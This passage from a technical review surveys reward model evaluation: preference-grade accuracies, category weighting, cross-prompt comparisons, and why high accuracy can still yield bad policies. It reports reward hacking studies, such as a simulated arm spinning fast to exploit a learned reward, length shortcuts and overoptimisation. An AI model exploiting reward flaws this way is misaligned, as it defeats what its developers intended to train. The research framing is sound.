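Without ties, a tau of 0.92 would mean ordering 96 percent of pairs correctly. The last row is further evidence that transfer depends on what the network learned before it was trained on any preferences.

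The 0.92 may be partly due to how the researchers made the failures. They replayed successful demonstrations with random noise added to the robot's movements, and they describe using this method for all five groups of tasks. A model could therefore do well on the new tasks partly by using jittery movement as a shortcut for spotting failure. The real-world results are a useful check on this, and they show a smaller gain. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised tau from 0.54 to 0.64 in new scenes at three universities.

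In those new scenes, the full Robometer model picked the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5 percent of the time. When one attempt was at the wrong task, it was right 97.6 percent of the time. The second test is much easier because the model only has to identify which task the robot is doing. An average of the two results would look excellent mostly because of the easier test.

There is less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. Liang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each of six sets of recordings, but one set has only 24 recordings, two for each combination of four tasks and three quality levels. Only 48 different pairs in that set show the same task at different quality levels, so most of its 500 comparisons must be repeats.

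Human judgements of robots seem harder to predict. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three general-purpose reward models' scores for real robot attempts with people's scores. The models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but 52 to 62 percent for using tools. In one example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but all three models' scores kept rising.

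Tian and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few real failures. That explanation is plausible and fits Liang and colleagues' finding that adding failures helped. But people may also agree less with each other about tool use than about simple placing, which would limit how well a reward model could agree with them on the harder tasks. Without an agreement rate for each task, the two explanations are difficult to separate.

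### Preferences that differ from the usual ones

Users can want different responses to the same task. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li test reward models on this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. In one set, which defines armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has three phrasings.

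Under this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses in the same order scores exactly 50 percent, however sensible its ranking is. It gets all three comparisons right when its top-ranked response is the right answer, two when its second is, one when its third is, and none when its fourth is, which makes 6 out of 12.

The smaller of Liu, Zeng and colleagues' models scores above 92 percent on RewardBench but 64.7 percent on *RMGAP*. The best model in Zhou and Li's main results scored 70 percent, and did better on chat (73.1 percent) than on writing (67.7) or reasoning (65.9). Two models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, scored about 55 percent and barely adjusted to the prompt.

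These results are less informative about people with unusual tastes. Every prompt states or strongly implies the style it calls for, so *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model responds to a stated preference. If someone likes terse answers but never says so, no reward model could infer that from the prompt and responses alone. The labels also come from the benchmark's design, so people might agree with the reward model in some of the cases counted as errors.

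### What a held-out-task score shows

A high score on a held-out task shows that the pattern a reward model learned predicts the labels on that task, but not that the pattern is a good one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was preferred, using either medical or financial questions. On other subjects, such as careers and home safety, the model trained on medical questions preferred the harmful answer 86.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on financial questions 94.9 percent. If the test labels had been reversed in the same way, these rates would have counted as high held-out accuracies.

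An average over several held-out tasks also predicts the result on a new task less precisely than it seems to. Liang and colleagues' 82.5 percent is the average of six settings, with results ranging from 75 to 90 percent. If we treat the six as a random sample, the 95 percent interval is about 76 to 89 percent for the average over all such settings and about 64 to 100 percent for a single new setting. More comparisons within the same six settings would hardly narrow the interval for a new setting, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between settings.

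Interpreting the score requires two other numbers from the same test: the accuracy of a similar model trained on the new task, and how often labellers agree with one another on that task. Comparing the score with the first number shows how much accuracy the model lost by not training on the task. The second is a lower bound on the highest accuracy possible. Stiennon and colleagues' news experiment has the agreement rate but no model trained on news. Touvron and colleagues' cross-test has the specialist models, but they were trained on some data from both tasks.

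With all these numbers, a developer could fairly say something like "trained on Reddit summaries, this model matches new labellers' choices on news summaries 66 percent of the time, 3 points less than a model trained on news". The 3-point figure is invented for this example. The claim covers those labellers, that kind of article and the models that wrote the summaries. A claim about medical reports would require a test on medical reports.

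## How should agreement be compared within and across categories?

Accuracies in different categories are hard to compare unless one knows how much people disagree in each. An average over categories also depends on each category's weight. Ranking outputs from different prompts against each other is even riskier, because ordinary training doesn't put their scores on a common scale.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

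When Meta's labellers compared answers for Llama 2 in 2023, they also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Touvron and colleagues reported accuracy for each grade:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
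| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

The safety model was right on almost all of the clearest safety pairs but only a little better than chance on the closest ones, so its overall accuracy of 64.5 percent is a poor guide to its accuracy on either group.

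Specialised training helped most on the pairs where labellers graded their preference as clearest. On safety pairs, the safety model had a small lead overall and a 4.4-point lead on the clearest pairs. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model led by 16.1 points on the clearest pairs and 2.5 on the closest. Labellers barely have a preference on the closest pairs, so there is little for either model to learn from them.

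Meta's training method probably widened the differences between grades. It used a modified loss, −log σ(m − k), where m is the margin between the two answers' scores and k is larger for stronger preferences. This pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. Touvron and colleagues found that it could improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose answers were easier to tell apart.

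Data filtering makes the 94.3 percent for safety harder to compare with the 80.7 percent for helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues left out any safety pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would also find safer answers better. Some of those labels would have been hard to predict, so leaving them out probably raised the safety accuracies.

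### How much of a gap can disagreement explain?

Human disagreement could in principle explain the whole drop in accuracy from the clearest pairs to the closest, since people may be almost evenly split on the closest ones. Touvron and colleagues say their labellers agreed more on clearer pairs, but we would need the agreement rate for each grade to work out how much of the drop disagreement explains.

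Suppose two labellers agreed on 90 percent of the "significantly better" helpfulness pairs and 60 percent of the "slightly better" ones. Both rates are invented. The formula that turns an agreement rate into a range of possible ceilings then gives:

| Helpfulness pairs | Accuracy | Possible ceiling | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 90.0–94.7% | 9.3–14.0 points |
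| Slightly better | 60.9% | 60.9–72.4% | 0–11.5 points |

With these rates, the model would certainly have room to improve on the clearest pairs, even though its accuracy is higher there. On the "slightly better" pairs, it might already be as accurate as possible.

The formula can give too low a ceiling when the labeller whose choice the model must predict also decides which category the pair belongs to. Suppose 80 percent of all labellers prefer answer A, but 95 percent of those with a strong preference do. A model that picks A will match 95 percent of the "significantly better" labels. A second labeller, chosen without regard to strength of preference, will match only 77 percent of them (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Putting 77 percent into the formula gives a ceiling of at most 86.7 percent, more than 8 points below the model's 95 percent. One solution is to have one group of labellers assign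 the pairs to categories and use a different group's choices to test the model.

Sorting pairs by subject avoids this problem, because the subject doesn't depend on the labeller's answer. *DualEval* reports how often two reward models matched people's choices in four domains, with ties excluded. LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, built one of the models, and the other is the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B:

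| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

LM Arena's model was 13.6 points more accurate on mathematics than on coding, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The gap for Skywork's model was almost the same, at 13.5 points. This suggests that the cause lies in the pairs rather than in a weakness of one model. People may agree more about mathematics, where wrong answers are often obvious, or both models may be worse at judging code. A second set of human labels for the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

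If people agreed on 80 percent of the mathematics pairs and 65 percent of the coding pairs, the ceiling on accuracy would be at most 88.7 percent for mathematics and 77.4 percent for coding. Disagreement between people could then account for most of the 13.6-point gap. If people instead agreed on 80 percent of the pairs in both domains, LM Arena's model would be at least 6 points below the ceiling on coding.

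When two models are tested on the same pairs, the higher score sets a lower bound on the ceiling, even if nobody has measured how often the labellers agree. LM Arena's model matched 73.9 percent of the coding choices, so the ceiling there must be at least that high, allowing for sampling error. Disagreement among labellers therefore can't explain why Skywork's model matched only 57.3 percent.

### How the weights change an average

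A reward model can be more accurate than another in every category and still have a lower overall accuracy:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% of 800 | 56% of 200 | 81.6% | 72% |
| Model B | 90% of 300 | 60% of 700 | 69.0% | 75% |

Model B does better on both kinds of pair, but its overall score is lower because 70 percent of its test pairs were hard, compared with 20 percent of Model A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Model B would score 84 percent on Model A's mix of pairs, and Model A would score 65.6 percent on Model B's mix.

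When developers test successive reward models on new data, accuracy could easily fall even as the models improve. Meta collected comparisons weekly, using answers from its latest chat models, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. If the chat models' answers became more alike in quality over time, later batches would contain more pairs that are hard to rank, which could lower accuracy. Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs avoids this problem.

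On a shared test set, a model that is better in every category wins however one weights the categories. But when each model is better in some categories, the weights can decide which comes out ahead. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give each of six domains equal weight, although the domains range from 102 to 495 prompts. Two of the models they tested change places if each prompt gets equal weight instead:

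| Domain | Prompts | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 41.9 | 46.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 86.5 | 96.6 |
| Several correct answers | 102 | 88.3 | 67.4 |
| **Equal weight per domain** | | **76.1** | **75.5** |
| **Equal weight per prompt** | | **80.3** | **82.4** |

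The smaller Skywork model scores higher in four of the six domains. It scores lower overall when the domains are weighted equally because of the last domain, which has about 5 percent of the prompts but a sixth of the weight. Without that domain, it would lead 77.1 to 73.6.

The last domain also uses a different measure. In the other five, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. In this one, a prompt can have several correct answers, as "Name a color of the rainbow" does. The score depends partly on whether the model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap in ratings between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. An average that includes this domain is therefore not simply an accuracy.

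Weighting domains equally keeps large domains from dominating the average, but it also gives more influence to the least precise results. If we treat all the scores as simple proportions, the larger model's average has a margin of error of about 2.2 points with equal domain weights and 1.7 points with equal prompt weights. The 0.6-point difference between the two models' domain averages is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

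A more useful average weights each category by how often it will come up when the reward model is in use. If a developer expects 60 percent of prompts to be about coding, coding accuracy should get 60 percent of the weight, even if the test set contains few coding pairs.

Some errors may also matter more than others. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. Yet the safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5 percent implies that at least 56 percent of the safety pairs had one of the two weakest preference grades. Weighting the four grades equally would give 72.9 percent. Reporting the accuracy for each grade alongside any average lets readers choose their own weights.

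### Can scores from different prompts be compared?

Ordinary training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so scores from different prompts generally aren't comparable. This makes accuracy hard to interpret when it includes pairs of answers to different prompts. For example, two answers to a coding question and two to a medical question form six pairs. Four of these pair a coding answer with a medical one, and their order depends partly on constants that the training labels don't determine. The scores may still be partly comparable because one network produces them all, but this has to be tested.

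The same problem affects any fixed cut-off, such as keeping every answer that scores above 2. To find prompts on which two language models both did badly, *DualEval* labels a pair of answers "both bad" if the higher score falls below a threshold set for the whole domain. If all the scores for a prompt happen to be low, two good answers could be labelled bad.

One solution is to have people compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this would also make the labels more accurate. Labellers find it easier to choose between answers that differ a lot in quality, and answers to different prompts tend to differ more than two answers from the same language model to the same prompt do.

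For example, suppose the true values of two answers to the same prompt differ by a normally distributed amount with a variance of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers will pick the better answer about 67.5 percent of the time. If some prompts also get better answers than others, the variance is larger for answers to different prompts. If it doubles, labellers will pick the better answer in about 72.5 percent of those comparisons.

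In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons between answers, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. The labels came from an existing "golden" reward model with added noise, rather than from people. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the golden model scored the picks. On both of Anthropic's dialogue datasets, helpfulness and harmlessness, the models trained on comparisons between different prompts picked higher-scoring answers.

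To find out why, they had the golden model score ten answers to each prompt. When they built the same-prompt pairs from the two middle answers, which were similar in quality, reward models often learned little of use, and comparisons between prompts helped substantially. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparisons between prompts helped less but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle pairs, so the benefit could be common in practice.

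The results don't show that people can reliably compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues assume that the difficulty of a choice depends only on the difference in value, but a person may find it much harder to compare a poem with a medical answer than to compare two poems. If the golden model learned from ordinary same-prompt comparisons, its scores also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would have affected the labels. Picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt doesn't test whether scores are comparable between prompts.

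A reward model can also score well on comparisons between prompts without judging the answers. Suppose, as in the example above, that differences between prompts double the variance. Assuming normal distributions, a model that ignored the answers and predicted only the average quality of answers to each prompt would order 75 percent of these pairs correctly. It would do no better than chance on two answers to the same prompt. Developers should therefore report accuracy within prompts and between prompts separately.

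### Ranking whole systems

Reward models can also rank whole language models by how often each one's answers win. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect this ranking if every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Ranking by average score also works if all the language models answer the same prompts, because each constant then affects them equally. In *DualEval*, 18 language models answered every prompt, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a Spearman's rho of at least 0.99 in all three domains.

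A reward model can rank systems well even if it often gets single pairs wrong. Suppose people prefer system X's answer to system Y's 60 percent of the time, and the reward model matches each person's choice with probability q, whichever system the person chose. Then

X's win rate according to the model − 50% = (2q − 1) × (X's win rate among people − 50%)

With q = 0.65, the model gives X a win rate of 53 percent, so its errors shrink X's lead but don't reverse it. The model would put X ahead about 73 percent of the time with 100 comparisons, and about 97 percent of the time with 1,000. This helps explain why the best conventional reward model tested by Frick and colleagues ranked 20 systems much as the voters did, even though it matched only two thirds of their votes.

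The formula fails if the reward model favours one system's style. If this bias raised Y's win rate by 4 percentage points, X's would drop from 53 to 49 percent, and collecting more comparisons would only increase the chance of wrongly ranking Y above X.

Something like this may have happened to Skywork's model in *DualEval*. On specialist knowledge, it matched 65.5 percent of human choices, almost as many as Frick and colleagues' best conventional model. But its ranking of the 18 systems correlated only weakly with the public leaderboard for expert prompts (rho = 0.25). LM Arena's model matched 71.5 percent of the choices, and its ranking had a rho of 0.87. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because each system answered 300 prompts and the systems ranged from 2nd to 181st on the leaderboard. LM Arena's model may have had an advantage, though, if its training data included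 votes like those behind the leaderboard.

### A failure that an overall result can hide

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for an agent playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. The agent starts at one of four points and can reach one of three jump pads, which launch it onto another island. Some reward models learned to favour runs that reached the left pad, and others favoured runs that reached the right pad.

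The labels came from a rule instead of people. The rule ranked runs that reached the target pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and it ranked shorter runs higher within each group. The researchers used 1,000 runs for training and 1,400 for testing. Comparing every pair of training runs gave 499,500 comparisons, which greatly overstates how much independent data there was.

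Jelley and colleagues tried two kinds of reward model. One used visual features that the agent had already learned from human gameplay, and the other used a random transformation of the image. They report that test accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons, although results varied for the model that used the random transformation.

The results for each target are less reassuring. For both pads, the model with learned features reached about 90 percent accuracy after 100 comparisons and 100 percent after about 500,000. With the random transformation, accuracy generally rose for the left pad but fell towards 20 percent for the right. If the left-pad model had been 90 percent accurate and the right-pad model 20 percent, their average would have been 55 percent. A reader who saw only that average could conclude that both models had learned almost nothing, even though one worked well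 and the other usually chose the worse run.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that the failing model learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84 percent of the successful runs to the right pad began. A model could learn this shortcut because the comparisons mixed runs from different starting points, which is much like comparing answers to different prompts.

The shortcut doesn't fully explain the result. The same agent produced the training and test runs, so a preference for the starting point with the most successes should have done better than chance on both. The 20 percent accuracy could also come from a mistake in training or scoring, since reversing every choice would make the model right 80 percent of the time. Measuring accuracy only on pairs of runs with the same starting point would show whether the model could pick the better run without that clue.

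## Does higher agreement produce a better policy?

Higher agreement usually produces a better policy when the gain in agreement is large. Among reward models that are already fairly accurate, more agreement often makes no measurable difference, particularly in reinforcement learning. The worst failures happen when a policy moves towards outputs unlike any in the training or test data. In one experiment, a robot arm trained with a reward model that ordered 96.6 percent of new pairs correctly succeeded on only 10 percent of attempts.

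### The case for accuracy

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of Llama 2's chat model. They reasoned that choosing the better of two answers is a well-defined task, while nobody knows the best way to evaluate a chat model as a whole. If everything else is equal, a more accurate reward model should therefore produce a better chat model. But everything else is rarely equal, because two reward models with different accuracies also differ in which pairs they get wrong. Meta also changed the training data and the policy along with the reward model.

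Frick and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2024, in which only the reward model varied:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each of nine reward models scored the responses. Its favourite became the preferred output in a pair, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of pairs, using direct preference optimisation.
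4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

Reward models that predicted human votes more accurately tended to produce policies that voters ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with its policy's standing, and RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with it among these top reward models.

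Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic, because accuracy was the best of several metrics tried on the same nine policies. The policies were also close in quality, with ratings from 1172 to 1216, so voters would choose the best over the worst about 56 percent of the time. The unmodified starting model was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models led to no improvement.

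Two conditions also made higher accuracy more likely to produce a better policy. Voters on the same website supplied both the labels used to measure accuracy and the final evaluation. All the responses used in training came from the starting model, so the policy could not search for unusual responses that its reward model overrated.

### Accurate reward models that taught the wrong behaviour

The clearest evidence against relying on accuracy comes from experiments on simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) labelled every comparison with a known formula, the true reward. Human disagreement therefore could not limit accuracy, and they could measure exactly how good each policy was.

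In Reacher, one of their tasks, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. To get attempts of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy and made it act at random between 0 and 100 percent of the time. They paired up 324 attempts in every possible way, for 52,326 training comparisons, and tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

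| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Training accuracy on Reacher was 95.4 percent, slightly below test accuracy, so overfitting can't explain the failure. Reinforcement learning also did find a policy that scored high on the learned reward. The failing policy averaged 45.0 on it, while the successful one averaged 3.4.

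That policy had learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The true reward does not depend on speed, but speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training attempts, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. As an invented example, suppose the learned score were 0.01 times the speed minus the distance to the target. If distance varies by 1 across the training attempts and speed by 10, speed can change the score by at most 0.1 and rarely affects which of two attempts scores higher. But a policy that reaches a speed of 1,000 gains 10 points from it, far more than it could gain by touching the target.

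The test attempts came from the same procedure as the training attempts, so they had the same accidental link between speed and reward and the same modest range of speeds. A bigger test set of the same kind would have given the same reassuring result.

In the feeding task, the reward model learned a different shortcut. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recorded attempts, so the model could rank them by how far in front of the mouth the spoon was, instead of by its distance from the mouth. This measure becomes negative behind the head, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves farther back. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in Reacher but couldn't fix this problem, because the spoon's position is relevant to feeding.

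When Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who made mistakes, the policies got worse even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent that had learned from less data. In the feeding task, reward models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those trained on clean labels when compared on data like the training set, which is all that validation accuracy measures. They were further from it in the situations the policy got into.

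The results are less one-sided within a single task. For feeding, accuracy rose from 89.1 to 96.0 to 97.6 percent as the dataset grew, and success rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 percent. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, is a partial exception to the pattern. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available in the reward model's input. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was correctly higher for the expert than for the trained policy, so the policy performed poorly mainly because reinforcement learning failed.

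These reward models were also tiny networks trained from scratch. A reward model built on a language model starts out much better at picking out the features of an answer that matter, but it can still learn shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in language models

Length is the best-known shortcut. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. Favouring longer summaries reduces accuracy only a little on ordinary validation pairs, because longer summaries often are better. But in reinforcement learning, it lets the policy raise its score easily by writing more.

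Singhal and colleagues found that policies do take this shortcut. Most of the increase in reward during their training runs came from longer outputs, and a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting model. If whoever judges the policy also likes longer answers, the shortcut raises measured quality, and a reward model that relies on it will look good.

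Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether reward models rely on shortcuts by editing answers to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the central fact, which should have changed the score, while others only reworded the answer, translated it or removed the name of the culture. The scores of the models that were most accurate on CARB, the researchers' own benchmark, changed mainly when the fact changed, while those of less accurate models changed more with the superficial edits. Accuracy on CARB therefore helped show which models relied on shortcuts, probably because the benchmark's wrong answers were wrong about the culture itself.

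Ordinary validation data may not reveal how reward models differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could score a trained policy's outputs very differently. Combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors.

### How a tiny error rate can allow a terrible policy

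Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Their measure of failure is regret, the share of the possible range of true reward that a policy loses:

regret = (best possible value − policy's value) / (best possible value − worst possible value)

For any one distribution of data, a small enough expected error guarantees low regret. How small it has to be depends on how rare the least common outputs are. But for any fixed error threshold, however low, a reward model can meet the threshold on some distributions and still lead to a policy with high regret.

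A reward model with high accuracy can still produce a bad policy. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 outputs from a policy have a true value close to 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The remaining output has a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it a 2. The reward model misranks only pairs that contain that output, so its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8 percent. A policy that maximises the score will write that output every time, and its regret will be 1, the worst possible.

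The harm depends on how hard the developer optimises. Best-of-n sampling selects the terrible output whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 1.6 percent of the time with 16 candidates and 63 percent of the time with 1,000. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The terrible output then has a probability of 13 percent when β is 0.2 and 96 percent when β is 0.1.

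The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that a highly accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens. An output that the reward model overrates is most dangerous when the policy can easily find it and the test data rarely contains it, as with the spinning arm.

### Overoptimisation

Optimising a policy against a reward model tends to improve it at first and then make it worse. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. As the penalties weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising. At the weakest penalties, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

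Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern using a large "golden" reward model in place of people. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in golden score roughly followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β (a different β from the penalty above) are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks. Two reward models could have the same accuracy on ordinary pairs but different values of β, so that one becomes harmful at a much smaller d.

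For best-of-N, d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N), which is 1.35 for N = 16 and 2.43 for N = 1,000, so even a large N doesn't move the outputs very far. Reinforcement learning can move them much further, which helps explain why accuracy predicts its results less well.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were merely random. Assume that each score is the output's true value plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines everything else. If ρ is the correlation between scores and true values, and a is the accuracy at picking the truly better output,

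ρ = sin(π(a − ½))

Best-of-N sampling achieves a share ρ of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give, and a share ρ² of the apparent rise in score is real:

| Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement | Share of the rise in score that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

In this idealised case, higher accuracy always gives a better policy, though the benefit shrinks as accuracy grows. Real quality never falls either, however many candidates the developer samples. (The table's accuracy is against the true order. Against single human labels, the same reward model would usually score lower.)

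Wen and colleagues found that some reward models deviated widely from this prediction. As optimisation increased, the golden score hardly dropped for some pairs of golden and trained reward models, but dropped noticeably for others with similar accuracy. Purely random errors can't cause such a drop, so the second group must have had errors that selection could exploit.

### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

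The same study measured how well accuracy predicts the final policy's performance. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each one as the golden model and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the available improvement a policy achieved when trained on the copy. If the policy scores 2 on the golden model before training, 5 after training on the copy, and would have scored 6 after training on the golden model, it has achieved 75 percent of the available improvement.

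Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies from reward models of similar accuracy still differed considerably. These correlations may be higher than they would be with human preferences, since the reward models differed mainly in how many random mistakes their training labels contained. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

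Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test pairs matched a middling response with a poor one, and PPO results when they matched a very good response with a middling one. This would make sense if PPO pushes the policy further, into a range where all the outputs score highly and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. Calibration was a very weak predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

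Malik and colleagues found a wider gap between the two uses. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. That policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests before training:

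| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different model lineage, or different training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

In the first row, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy. The best result of all, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. (Chance is about 25 percent on most of RewardBench 2, so a score of 50 is much better than it sounds.)

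The last row is more surprising because the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while the worst reward model, in the first row, improved it by 6.1. The model in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. It was still better for selecting good Tulu responses in best-of-N sampling, where it scored 56.4 and the model in the first row scored 48.0.

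Malik and colleagues confirmed that the gap persisted with a weaker penalty for drift, but they did not establish its cause. They also found that reward models slightly favour outputs from the language model they started from. A policy trained on a reward model from another model family might therefore learn to imitate that family's style without improving its answers, though nobody has tested this explanation on these policies.

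For each reward model, they report the best version of the policy from any point in training, which probably hides some overoptimisation. A policy that improved and later collapsed would still appear in the table with its best score.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason for the mismatch. It proves that reinforcement learning progresses slowly if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a policy tends to produce, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

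The simplest case is a policy that chooses among a few fixed outputs. A step of training changes the raw number behind output y's probability in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the current probability of writing y. If every common output scores close to the average, all of these changes are small. Accuracy doesn't appear in the expression, because the order of the scores says nothing about how far apart they are.

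Suppose the policy writes each of three outputs a third of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Output | True value | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Reward model 1 orders all three pairs correctly, while reward model 2 orders only two correctly. At the start of training, though, the policy's true value rises about 60 times as fast with reward model 2, because that model strongly discourages the one bad output. With unlimited training, reward model 1 would lead to A and reward model 2 only to B, but real training usually stops long before then.

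Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 50 would fix this example, but a single multiplier wouldn't generally fix a reward model whose scores are far apart on some prompts and barely differ on others. Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), divide scores by their spread within each prompt. This should remove much of the effect, but it also amplifies small errors when all the outputs are about equally good.

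The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate the outputs of one language model but barely separate those of another, so it could train the first well and the second poorly. That fits Malik and colleagues' last row, but they don't report the spread, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

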